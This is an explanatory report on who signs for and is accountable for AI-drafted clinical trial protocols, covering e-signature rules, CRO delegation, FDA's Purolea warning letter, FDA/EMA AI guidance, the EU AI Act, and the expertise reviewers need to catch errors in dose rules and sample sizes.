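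Companies must also have and follow written policies that hold people accountable and responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. The stated purpose is to deter falsification of records and signatures. Such a policy should make it hard for a signatory to avoid responsibility by claiming that an assistant used her password. Part 11 doesn't set a standard of care for reading the document. A company could make it a disciplinary matter to sign for "review" without having read the text, but Part 11 doesn't require this.

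Text drafted by AI complicates signing for "authorship". An electronic signature belongs to an individual person, so an LLM can't sign as the author of the eligibility section. If the medical writer who prompted it signs instead, the record shows a human author for a threshold that possibly no human chose. The system must keep an audit trail of when users create or change a record. This would show the writer adding the text, but it might not show where the text came from unless the company or an AI-specific rule requires more.

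### Four different statements

People often treat a signature as a single assurance that everything is in order. In practice it might express any of four things, and different people are in a position to express them. For the kidney threshold in the gout protocol, they could be these:

| Statement | Who could honestly make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I approve this protocol." | An executive whom the company has authorised | Whether she read the dosing section |
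| "I have read this protocol." | The medical writer | Whether the threshold is right |
| "This threshold is accurate." | The pharmacologist who worked it out | Whether the company should run the trial |
| "I accept responsibility for this protocol." | An executive who can commit the sponsor | Whether anyone checked the threshold |

The statements can also fail in different ways. "I have read this" is false if the signer skipped a section. "This is accurate" is false if the threshold is wrong, however carefully the signer worked. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" turns it into a statement about what she believed, which she can make honestly even if the threshold is wrong. Approval, like a vote, can be unauthorised or foolish, but it's hard to call it false. Accepting responsibility is a commitment to answer for what happens, and someone can make it without any knowledge of kidney medicine.

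The existing signatures cover these statements unevenly. The sponsor's signatory approves the protocol. The investigator agrees to follow it, which is a fifth kind of statement, and in the United States also affirms having read the brochure. The company's representative on Form 1571 makes promises for the sponsor. The required wording doesn't have any of them vouch that the protocol's numbers are right, and accuracy isn't among Part 11's examples of what a signature can mean. Authorship comes closest, since people usually vouch for what they write.

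This mattered less when people wrote every section, because the pharmacologist who worked out the threshold would have been embarrassed to get it wrong. If a drafting tool supplied the number, the executive's signature looks the same, but she can no longer assume that someone had that personal reason to get it right.

### What a sponsor can transfer

The person who wrote the protocol may work for a contract research organization (CRO) rather than the sponsor. In that case, GCP calls for a written agreement, and any activity the agreement doesn't specifically transfer stays with the sponsor. For an IND, the sponsor must also give FDA the CRO's name and address, identify the study and list the obligations transferred.

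Because the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility, it should assess whether the CRO is suitable, have access to relevant information such as the CRO's procedures and performance measures, and oversee important work, even when the CRO subcontracts it. Under the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, the sponsor can also delegate tasks by written contract but remains responsible for them. Under US regulations, a CRO answers directly to FDA for any obligation it has taken on.

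Suppose the gout company hires a CRO to write the protocol, and the CRO's writers use a drafting tool. The contract lists "protocol preparation" but doesn't mention checking the dose rules against the company's own studies. The CRO assumes the company's pharmacologist will do this, since she has the data, while the company assumes it has paid for a finished protocol. Under the GCP guideline's default rule, the check was probably the company's job, though the two sides could argue about what "preparation" covers. Specifying in the contract who would make the check would settle the matter before anyone signed the protocol.

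The guideline defines a service provider as a person or organisation. A sponsor can therefore transfer work to the company that sells an AI tool, if that company agrees to do it, but not to the model. When the sponsor's staff use the tool under an ordinary software licence, the sponsor hasn't transferred the drafting to anyone.

When a trial has several sponsors, they should divide their responsibilities in a documented agreement, and any responsibility that the agreement doesn't assign belongs to all of them. For example, if a university and a company jointly sponsor a trial and their agreement doesn't assign the checking of AI-drafted sections, both would be responsible for it, even if each assumed that the other had done it.

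Investigators can also delegate trial work, but they keep ultimate responsibility for it. They should keep a record of the people they delegate to and make sure those people are qualified. An investigator who signs after reading only a research nurse's summary of a 150-page protocol, perhaps written with an LLM's help, makes the same commitments as one who has read every page.

### One accountable name or several

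Many people contribute to a protocol, so it may make sense for each of them to sign a part. The GCP guideline supports this to some extent, since it says the sponsor's records should show authors, reviewers and approvers as appropriate. The pharmacologist who signs for the dosing section can honestly vouch for its kidney-function threshold, while an executive who signs for the whole protocol can't. An investigator with a question about that threshold would also rather find the pharmacologist's name.

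The case for a single signatory is that someone has to decide whether the trial as a whole should go ahead. Ten specialists may each be satisfied with their own section even if the trial is too demanding for patients or addresses a question that doesn't need answering. When all ten sign, it's also easier for each to ignore a problem by assuming that someone else will deal with it.

A document can also carry many signatures without showing who checked what. In a question to the trade magazine BioPharm International, published in *Signatures*, a company said an auditor had complained that as many as ten reviewers signed its documents, with names and titles, but the company hadn't defined what each was responsible for reviewing. The exchange wasn't specifically about trial protocols, but the same problem could easily arise with one. If a statistician signs beside "review", a reader can't tell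 whether she checked the sample size, read the whole protocol or looked only at the pages she was sent.

Both arrangements could miss the danger in the liver example. The observation period belongs to the dosing section, the delay in toxicity is a matter for the pharmacologist, and the people who choose the sites forecast enrolment. Three section-level signatures could all be accurate while the trial remained dangerous. A single executive would be even less likely to notice the problem, because she would probably have seen neither the article nor the spreadsheet.

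It is probably better for specialists to sign for defined sections and for one person to approve the whole protocol after confirming that someone has taken responsibility for each question that crosses sections. M11's fixed headings make this easier because a signature can refer to "Section 6" without ambiguity. This arrangement adds work, especially for amendments, since a change to the dose might require three people to sign again. Three new signatures would be absurd for a corrected telephone number but seem reasonable for a change in how long doctors wait before raising the dose.

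### A specimen attestation

A section-level signature needs wording that makes clear what the specialist did. The example below, for the pharmacologist who signs for the treatment section of the liver trial, is illustrative and doesn't come from any regulator or company.

> I have read all of Section 6 in version 2.0 of this protocol. An LLM drafted the passages marked in the attached list. For every dose, threshold and observation period in Section 6, I opened the source given in the list and judged that it supports the number for this drug and these patients. I also compared the observation period with the expected onset of side effects and the forecast rate of enrolment, and my comparison is attached. I did not check the sample size or the statistical analysis. I approve Section 6 for the sponsor, which remains responsible for the whole protocol.

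In the first clause, the signer confirms having read the text, which the US forms require only for the brochure. The clause also specifies the version. M11 leaves version numbers to the sponsor's discretion, so a sponsor using this clause would have to assign them consistently.

The second clause records where the text came from, because "authorship" under Part 11 can't show that a machine wrote it. Later readers would usually assume that a qualified person thought of the number, and from this clause they can see that this may not be true for those passages.

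The third clause of the specimen comes closest to vouching for accuracy. It describes what the pharmacologist did and concluded, so she can sign it honestly even if the source later turns out to be wrong. The words "for this drug and these patients" guard against a tool copying a sensible threshold from a trial of another treatment. The citation would be genuine and the number would match the source, but she couldn't honestly sign the clause.

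The fourth clause covers an omission, so it has to specify the comparison in advance. The question would differ between trials. For the gout protocol, it might be how much drug builds up in patients whose kidney function is just above the threshold.

The fifth clause limits what the signature covers, which would have addressed the auditor's complaint. It also shows the person approving the whole protocol that someone still needs to sign for the sample size. The sixth clause separates approval from responsibility, so that the pharmacologist doesn't appear to take on personally the responsibilities that GCP assigns to the sponsor.

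People could come to sign this statement routinely. In a long section, the third clause might take days of work, and a reviewer with only an afternoon would be tempted to check only a few sources and hope the rest are right. More specific statements are also easier to prove false, so company lawyers may prefer vague ones. The attachments offer some protection against routine signing because an auditor can ask to see the page where the pharmacologist compared 28 days with two months. The signature alone doesn't show whether she made that comparison.

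## What regulators require when AI wrote or checked the text

A sponsor that adopted the specimen attestation would do more than regulators require. Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a binding rule specifically for AI-drafted protocols. Sponsors have to work out their duties from older trial law, guidance that is mostly about other uses of AI, and one enforcement case in drug manufacturing.

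### Binding rules and guidance

A regulation that doesn't mention AI still binds a sponsor that uses it. In the United States, Parts 50, 56 and 312 of FDA's regulations cover informed consent, ethics review and investigational new drug applications. Guidance sets out a regulator's recommendations, and a company can usually comply with the law in some other way. The good clinical practice (GCP) guideline has more force in the EU than in the United States, because the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to take appropriate account of it when they draw up a protocol, while FDA treats its edition of the guideline as a recommendation.

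FDA's clearest enforcement statement about AI-written documents comes from manufacturing, where the rules are good manufacturing practice (GMP) rather than GCP. GMP covers how the company makes the gout tablet, but the protocol, which sets who takes the tablet and how often, falls under the trial rules.

### The Purolea warning letter

In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had sold products without testing them for microbes, and it marketed two unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes.

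The firm also told the inspectors that it used AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. In its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA wrote that a firm using AI this way must check that the documents are accurate and comply with GMP. It called the failure to do so a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures. FDA found a violation because the firm hadn't reviewed the AI-written documents, and the letter doesn't point to a wrong number in any of them.

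The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The firm replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent never told it. FDA cited the reply as an example of overreliance on AI. As with the missing comparison in the liver example, someone could have read every document the agents wrote and found each one sensible without learning that the firm needed to validate its process.

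Purolea had already stopped production. FDA wrote that if the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This covers advice as well as finished documents, so a firm couldn't comply by signing only the final version of each procedure.

According to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the letter was the first in which FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI under GMP. The firm also had insects in its factory and would probably have received a warning letter anyway, so the letter is limited evidence of how FDA treats reliance on AI. It also gives FDA's view of the law and isn't a court ruling.

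Some of the advice lawyers have drawn from the case goes further than the letter. For example, Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* recommends audit trails showing that human reviewers find and fix gaps in AI-generated text. FDA didn't demand such records from Purolea, but they would make it much easier for a firm to prove that someone had done the review.

### Why the case is only an analogy for protocols

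FDA couldn't cite 211.22(c) against a sponsor that signed a protocol without reading it, because that rule covers drug manufacturing. The IND regulations don't require sponsors to have an equivalent of the manufacturer's quality unit, with a legal duty to approve or reject the protocol. A sponsor may have a quality department that audits its trials, but the regulations don't give it the power to reject a protocol's dosing section.

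A manufacturer can use a procedure for years before an inspector reads it, whereas FDA receives a protocol before the first participant takes the drug. FDA can put on hold a trial that would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also stop a later-phase trial whose protocol is clearly deficient in design for its stated objectives. These powers depend on what the protocol contains, regardless of who or what wrote it.

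The letter's reasoning still applies fairly well to trial sponsors. Purolea had a legal duty, used a tool to help with it, and remained responsible when the tool left something out. A sponsor also keeps its duties when it uses a tool. DLA Piper suggests that companies look for the same risk in their other regulated functions. But a sponsor's lawyer could reasonably argue that the trial regulations provide no direct basis for FDA's specific remedy, which is to have an authorised person clear every AI output.

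European manufacturing rules may become stricter about language models than the FDA was with Purolea. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide for consultation. The draft would keep generative AI and LLMs out of critical manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical uses, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring the output is suitable. Manufacturers don't have to follow the annex until the Commission adopts a final version and it takes effect. Even then, it would apply to making medicines, not writing protocols.

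### The seven steps in FDA's draft guidance

FDA's main document on AI in drug development does cover clinical trials. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft that applies when an AI model produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps for establishing whether people can trust the model in a particular role:

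1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define its context of use, including what the model does and what other evidence the company will consider.
3. Assess the risk that a wrong output will lead to a harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

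If the model falls short at the last step, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or drop the proposed use.

The third step combines two ratings into an overall risk. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be. In FDA's example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. All participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose, and the sponsor now wants an AI model to choose who can go home. The model alone would decide and a mistake could kill someone, so both ratings and the overall risk are high.

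In another example, an AI system uses images of vials to check that each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The same reasoning would apply to the liver trial, where the question would be how long doctors should observe each patient before raising the dose. A wrong answer could cause serious harm. The tool has little influence if the pharmacologist works out the period from the article and the enrolment forecast, and then compares her answer with the tool's 28 days. That independent calculation resembles measuring the vials. Reading "28 days" and finding it reasonable does not, because the number still comes from the tool.

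The draft has one recommendation specifically about human reviewers. When a use involves a "human in the loop", FDA recommends evaluating how well the human and the AI perform together, not just the model alone. For a drafting tool, a sponsor might put known errors into several dosing sections and count how many remain after the pharmacologist's review.

Other parts of the draft are hard to apply to a commercial LLM. Where applicable, the plan should describe the model's architecture, its training and the data used for any pre-training, but a company that licenses an LLM from a vendor usually can't provide all of this. FDA asks for more detail when the risk is higher and allows that some items may not apply. Still, the sponsor of a high-risk use might have to rely heavily on its own tests of the tool.

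### When the drafting exclusion stops applying

FDA's draft guidance doesn't address AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission. The protocol is part of the IND, so a sponsor could argue that the guidance doesn't apply to any AI tool that helps write it.

But FDA limits the exclusion to uses that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results, and many sentences in a protocol affect at least one of these. The draft also defines regulatory decision-making broadly enough to include both FDA's own decisions and actions sponsors take under the IND rules. A dose rule that a model proposed could therefore count as information supporting such a decision.

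The draft has no list of protocol tasks, but its wording suggests roughly these answers:

| What the AI does | What depends on it | Within the draft's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves approved text into the M11 template | Nothing, if the text stays the same | No |
| Drafts the background on gout | Usually little | Probably not |
| Writes up a kidney threshold that the pharmacologist calculated | Safety, if it changes the number | Probably not, if someone compares the text with the calculation |
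| Proposes the kidney threshold from older protocols | Who receives the drug | Probably yes |
| Predicts a dose in place of a dose-selection study | How much everyone receives | Yes |
| Checks the dosing section for errors | Whether reviewers look further | Unclear |

A single tool could do several of these jobs, so a company can't classify it once and apply that classification to every section. A checking tool is the hardest to classify. It adds nothing to the protocol, but it affects patient safety if the pharmacologist skips her own check because the tool found no errors.

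Reading the guidance as excluding all drafting seems hard to defend, though it would be simpler for sponsors. The guidance would then cover a dose chosen by a statistical model but not the same dose chosen by an AI that drafted the text. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about the scope to ask early. It also lists a contact at its Center for Clinical Trial Innovation for discussing AI in a trial's design before the sponsor formally submits the design to its IND.

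### Still a draft in mid-2026

At the end of June 2026, the FDA drug centre's page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed the document as a draft. By November, FDA (2026) was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, following an executive order that applies to federal agencies, so anyone looking for a final version may need to search under another name.

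FDA has also lost several leaders of its AI work. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's named contact on the 2025 draft, told the publication that it was now unclear who led FDA-wide efforts.

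A final version wouldn't make the seven steps law, because FDA's final guidance is also generally nonbinding. It would still matter in practice, since sponsors don't want to have to justify ignoring advice from the agency that approves their drugs.

### What FDA and EMA expect of people

On 14 January 2026, FDA (2026) announced ten general principles that it had developed with EMA for using AI to generate evidence throughout a drug's life cycle. The first, as listed in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, is "Human-centric by design". Others include a clear context of use, multidisciplinary expertise, and data governance and documentation.

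The EMA and FDA's principles for good AI practice could apply to AI-enabled trial design, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), but following them is voluntary. They do not replace existing requirements for a drug's quality, safety and efficacy (JD Supra, *Model Behavior*).

The principles are too general to give a signatory much guidance. "Human-centric" describes an aim, and a company could claim to share it however little time its pharmacologist spent on the dosing section. The principle of multidisciplinary expertise is more useful, because errors like the one in the liver example span more than one department.

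EMA was more specific about AI-written text in its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicines life cycle. It expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, edit, translate or review product information, such as the leaflet in a medicine's box. EMA warns that language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, so companies need a quality review before they submit anything. This warning applies at least as strongly to a dose rule in a protocol as to a leaflet, although a protocol isn't product information.

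The paper also takes a risk-based approach to AI in trials. If a model poses a high risk to patients or could strongly influence a regulatory decision, regulators may ask for details such as its architecture, training data and test results. Like the joint principles, a reflection paper isn't binding. It gives sponsors a good idea of what EMA's assessors might ask, but doesn't set a fixed procedure for approving an AI-assisted protocol.

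### FDA's pilot for early-phase trials

FDA has also proposed a pilot of AI in early-phase trials, where the liver problem would arise. FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), published on 29 April, lists dose escalation, safety monitoring and patient recruitment among the possible uses. The pilot would recruit sponsors with early-phase trials and follow principles aligned with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency. FDA would also apply the considerations in its 2025 draft.

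The plan builds on two trials that report results to FDA as they emerge, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Makes Moves to Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm*. Those trials concern how quickly data reach the agency, so they offer little evidence on whether AI can help design a protocol safely.

FDA asked the public how to measure the pilot's success, including how to assess agreement between AI-supported decisions and traditional ones. Agreement is easy to measure, but a tool that correctly rejected an outdated design would score poorly on it. FDA also asked how to judge AI's effect on side effects and on departures from the protocol. It didn't ask how a person should review an AI-drafted protocol or what that person should sign.

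Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, expect the pilot's metrics and controls to become an unofficial template for what FDA wants from other sponsors. They also warn that unclear or overly prescriptive expectations could lead to costly box-checking that does little to reduce risk.

The pilot's timetable has probably slipped. Mondaq reported that FDA expected to select participants by August 2026, but FDA (2026) then extended the comment period in late May. By July, companies and academics were asking the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives and set up a governance structure with specific goals, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. In September, FDA (2026) opened applications for a separate programme, the Expedited IND Pilot. For now, the AI pilot places no duties on sponsors.

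### Does the EU AI Act cover a drafting tool?

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

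Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If these rules applied to the gout protocol, the company couldn't choose an executive to sign the AI-drafted dosing section just because they were available.

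The rules for high-risk AI systems probably don't apply to a tool that drafts a protocol. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. A drafting tool wouldn't normally be a medical device, because it doesn't normally diagnose or treat an individual patient. Software that calculates each participant's next dose during the trial might be one.

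A system can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not writing or checking trial protocols. The Act classifies systems by listed use, not by a general estimate of harm, so a protocol tool is not high-risk on this ground even though a mistake in a protocol could harm more people than a mistake in one hiring decision.

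Sponsors may also be able to use the Act's exemption for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A drafting tool that a drug company built only for its own trials might qualify, although a regulator could argue that writing a protocol for a commercial product isn't purely scientific research. The exemption is less likely to cover a general-purpose LLM, because its developer also sells it for writing emails and computer code. The exemption matters less if the tool isn't high-risk, since Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply anyway.

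The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sponsor could still use Article 26 as a model now and require that whoever oversees a drafting tool has the competence and authority to reject its output.

### What is mandatory today, and who must be told

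When a sponsor uses an ordinary AI tool to draft or check a protocol, its binding duties come mostly from rules that don't mention AI. In its 2025 draft, FDA reminds sponsors that any use of AI must comply with existing regulations on consent, ethics review and INDs. In the EU, sponsors must take account of GCP whether or not they use AI. Under both systems, the sponsor is as responsible for a protocol drafted by AI as for one written by its staff.

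No general rule in either system appears to require the sponsor to mark AI-drafted passages, test the reviewers, or have an authorised person clear each output as Purolea must. A careful sponsor may still want to do all three, based on guidance, analogy or its own judgement.

The US application form has no field for disclosing AI use in writing the protocol, and the EU's list of application documents doesn't include a statement about it. FDA's draft guidance recommends, but does not require, that sponsors whose AI use falls within its scope discuss the model with the agency. EMA's assessors may also ask about a high-risk model. If a regulator asks, the sponsor must answer truthfully.

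The AI Act has a disclosure rule for some AI-generated text that organisations publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Sponsors publish many protocols, but a properly reviewed and signed protocol would probably be exempt, because the rule excludes text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

Ethics committees also have no general right to be told automatically that AI was used, although a committee or hospital can add a question about it to its own application form. The committee needs to know which sections the tool drafted, which numbers it proposed, and who checked them, because "We used an LLM" could mean that the tool corrected grammar or that it invented a dose rule. Unless its form asks for these details, a committee reviewing the liver trial could approve the 28-day observation period without learning that an LLM proposed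 it.

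## What the person who signs must be competent to judge

Knowing who checked an AI-proposed number is useful only if that person could have recognised a wrong one. A physician who has treated gout for thirty years may not be able to tell whether a kidney-function threshold is safe for a new tablet. Trial rules call for qualified people throughout but mostly leave the sponsor to decide who is qualified to approve a protocol.

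### What the rules ask for

One principle in EMA's text of the GCP guideline is that the people who design and conduct trials should be "qualified by education, training and experience" for their own tasks. The guideline lists statisticians, clinical pharmacologists and physicians among the specialists a sponsor should use, but it calls for only the signatory's name and title.

It is more specific about some other roles. A qualified physician, or a dentist where appropriate, should have overall responsibility for participants' medical care, and investigators should provide evidence of their qualifications.

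The sponsor should also keep records showing that its staff involved in "trial conduct" are qualified. The guideline defines trial conduct to include planning, so an inspector could reasonably ask what qualified the pharmacologist to set the dose, or the executive to approve it. The sponsor would have to answer with CVs and training records, because there is no licence to show.

The statistician is the closest thing to a required specialist approver. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of another ICH guideline, recommends that the responsible staff, including the trial statistician, approve the protocol and its amendments. It also assumes that an "appropriately qualified and experienced statistician" will be responsible for all statistical work. A sponsor that lets a vice president approve a protocol alone departs from this advice, although the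 statistician's approval needn't be a signature on the title page. E9 mainly covers later-phase trials and applies to earlier ones only as far as possible, so it carries less weight in the liver trial.

Statisticians themselves have struggled to define "qualified". *Qualified statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry* (EFSPI Working Group, 1999) reported a broad consensus on a statistics degree or equivalent plus more than three years' experience in medical statistics. A mathematics degree with over a year of statistics courses would count as equivalent. But *Considerations on what constitutes a ‘qualified statistician’ in regulatory guidelines* (Gerlinger, Edler and colleagues, 2011) reported that no consensus appeared to exist. The 1999 definition is a sensible starting point for an employer, but a statistician who has worked only on vaccine trials could meet it without ever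 having seen a design for raising the dose of a cancer drug.

EU law sets stricter qualifications for investigators than for the people who design trials. Article 49 of the Clinical Trials Regulation requires the investigator to be a doctor or a member of another profession that the member state recognises for this role. Everyone else involved in conducting the trial must have suitable education, training and experience. It isn't clear that this second requirement covers the person who signs for the sponsor, because the regulation's definition of good clinical practice lists designing and conducting a trial as separate activities.

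The regulation's annexes, published on EUR-Lex, also require the sponsor to submit investigators' CVs and describe any previous GCP training, but they contain no similar requirement for the person who signs the protocol. By signing the application for a substantial modification, the sponsor confirms it is satisfied that the information is complete and that the documents accurately describe what is known. An executive who signs for the sponsor can't satisfy herself about a new dose just by reading the amended section, so in practice she is confirming that she trusts whoever worked it out.

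US regulations require sponsors to choose investigators and monitors who are qualified by training and experience, but set no qualification for the sponsor's signatory. None of these American, European or international rules appears to specify a degree, licence or examination for that role.

### The expertise needed to find an error

The table below uses invented errors from the gout trial. Each would look reasonable to an educated reader without the relevant expertise.

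| Part of the protocol | Error | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose rule | Gives the full dose to people with poor kidney function because healthy volunteers tolerated it | Clinical pharmacologist |
| Eligibility | Excludes everyone taking diuretics, which many people with gout need | Physician who treats gout |
| Endpoint | Counts gout attacks only in the first two months, when lowering uric acid can itself trigger attacks | Physician who treats gout, with a statistician |
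| Sample size | Assumes that the tablet will halve the number of patients who have attacks | Statistician and physician together |
| Safety monitoring | Tests kidney function monthly, although animals developed damage within a week | Toxicologist and drug-safety physician |
| Consent | Lists the blood tests but omits the risk of more attacks after stopping current treatment | Someone experienced in consent, ideally with a patient |

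The sample size is the part that people are most likely to leave to one specialist. Suppose 40% of patients on placebo will have an attack during the trial, and the company hopes the tablet will reduce this to 20%. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

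Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have an attack in each group. If p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.2, the trial needs 79 patients per group. If the tablet actually reduces attacks only to 30%, the trial needs 354 per group, and a trial with 79 per group would have about a 26% chance of detecting the benefit.

A statistician can confirm that 79 follows from the assumptions but may not know whether a reduction to 20% is realistic. A physician may know that similar drugs have never done so well, but not how much this affects the sample size. The GCP guideline calls for a clinical justification of the sample size as well as the calculation, so a statistician's signature alone isn't enough.

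One person is unlikely to find all six errors. Even someone with unusually broad training, such as a physician who is also a clinical pharmacologist, would probably need a statistician and a toxicologist. It is also hard to tell from someone's degrees how well they know a particular drug. A pharmacologist who has spent her career on antibodies might be a poor choice to check a protocol for a tablet that leaves the body through the kidneys.

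The person who approves the whole protocol needs a different kind of competence. She should know which questions the specialists had to answer and notice when an answer avoids the question. If the statistician tells her that the sample size is "standard for this indication", she should see that this doesn't explain why the company expects attacks to halve. She also needs enough authority to delay the trial. The GCP guideline already accepts shared expertise for ethics committees, whose members need only be qualified collectively.

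Competent sign-off is harder for small sponsors. A university doctor who initiates and runs her own trial may sign as both sponsor and investigator, with no pharmacology department to consult. An LLM will probably be most tempting to someone in her position, because it offers plausible answers on subjects where she has no colleague to ask and is least able to judge the answers herself.

### How the Qualified Person certifies medicines

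EU medicines law already requires a named individual with defined qualifications to sign for safety-critical work. A Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer releases it, including batches for trials. If the gout tablet is unauthorised and comes from a factory outside the EU, the trial application must normally include a QP's certification that manufacturing meets standards at least equivalent to the EU's. Yet someone whose qualifications the law doesn't define can sign the protocol in the same application.

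Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a QP normally needs a university qualification from a course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject. The course must cover specified topics, such as pharmacology, toxicology and pharmaceutical analysis. The QP also needs at least two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer, although a longer degree can reduce this.

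The Qualified Person (QP) certifies only that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to good manufacturing practice and the relevant authorisation. A QP could truthfully certify that every tablet contains 10 mg even if 10 mg is too much for half the trial's participants.

Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide allows QPs to delegate tasks and rely on the company's quality system rather than personally repeat every test, but they should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. They also need detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for and should be able to show that their training is up to date.

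The QP's certification duty stays the same when AI produces some of the records. The EU's draft Annex 22 covers AI in manufacturing but doesn't specifically set out what a QP must know before certifying an AI-written document.

The rule on reliance would work well for protocols. An executive could rely on the pharmacologist's kidney threshold if she had evidence that the pharmacologist had the right experience and had checked the number. The batch certificate is a less helpful model because a QP can compare a tablet's contents with a written specification. In a protocol, the company decides what the dose should be, and there may be no agreed answer to compare it with.

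### How engineers seal drawings

In the United States, engineers who offer services to the public need a state licence. Requirements vary, but the usual route is an accredited engineering degree, an exam on fundamentals, about four years' experience and a second exam in a particular field. A licensed engineer can then put a personal seal on drawings for a bridge or building.

An engineer's seal means that the engineer prepared the work or had "responsible charge" of it, that is, real control over the technical decisions. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers bars engineers from signing documents that cover subjects in which they lack competence or that were prepared outside their direction and control. On a large project, one engineer may coordinate the work and seal the whole set of documents if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have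 sealed their own parts. This is close to having specialists sign sections of a protocol before one person approves it.

The society's ethics board also considered AI in its Case 24-02, in which an engineer used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it didn't consider using the software unethical in itself. The opinion is ethical guidance for the profession and doesn't have the force of a state licensing rule.

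A ban on signing work prepared outside one's control would be awkward to apply to AI-drafted protocols. A pharmacologist could claim to have controlled the work if she gave the AI tool the company's studies, set its instructions and reworked the dose rule. She could hardly claim that if she received a finished section and signed it the next day.

Engineering licensing is also somewhat less strict than the comparison implies. Many states exempt engineers who design products for their employer, so those who design a car or a washing machine may not need a licence. A pharmacologist at a drug company is in a similar position. Lawmakers have often relied on the company and its regulator in such cases, so requiring a licence for protocol signatories would be a larger change than the bridge example suggests.

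A licence could also do harm if it encouraged companies to treat one examination as proof of competence in every disease. It seems more useful to require defined expertise for each section of the protocol, and a record of why the sponsor chose the person who signs it.

### What AI adds to the competence required

A reviewer who understands kidney medicine still needs to know something about the tool that wrote the dosing section. *Responsible Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Research Professionals*, a white paper from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), explains that an LLM predicts likely text and can give a wrong answer confidently. In its example, a model can complete "2 + 2" because the answer is common in its training data, but may get an unusual sum of five-digit numbers wrong.

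Current tools can often pass calculations to ordinary software, so the example is somewhat dated. A statistician still has to find out whether the tool calculated the figure of 79 or took it from a similar protocol. She can repeat the calculation in a minute. She should also expect the tool's typical mistakes to change when the vendor updates the model. Experience with last year's version may leave her looking for errors that the new version rarely makes.

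Tracing a claim to its source takes more skill than checking that the citation exists. ACRP describes an LLM's answer that Russia had sent 49 bears into space, which cited two news stories that didn't exist. About a year later, a model produced essentially the same answer but cited real articles, which were written by or quoted the person who had reported the original mistake. A reviewer who opened one would have found the claim about the bears mentioned there and might have accepted the citation.

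The same thing could happen with the gout protocol if a cited article mentioned the threshold "60" only as a limit that turned out to be unsafe. The pharmacologist would have to understand the article's argument to notice. An assistant without that training could do little more than check that the link works.

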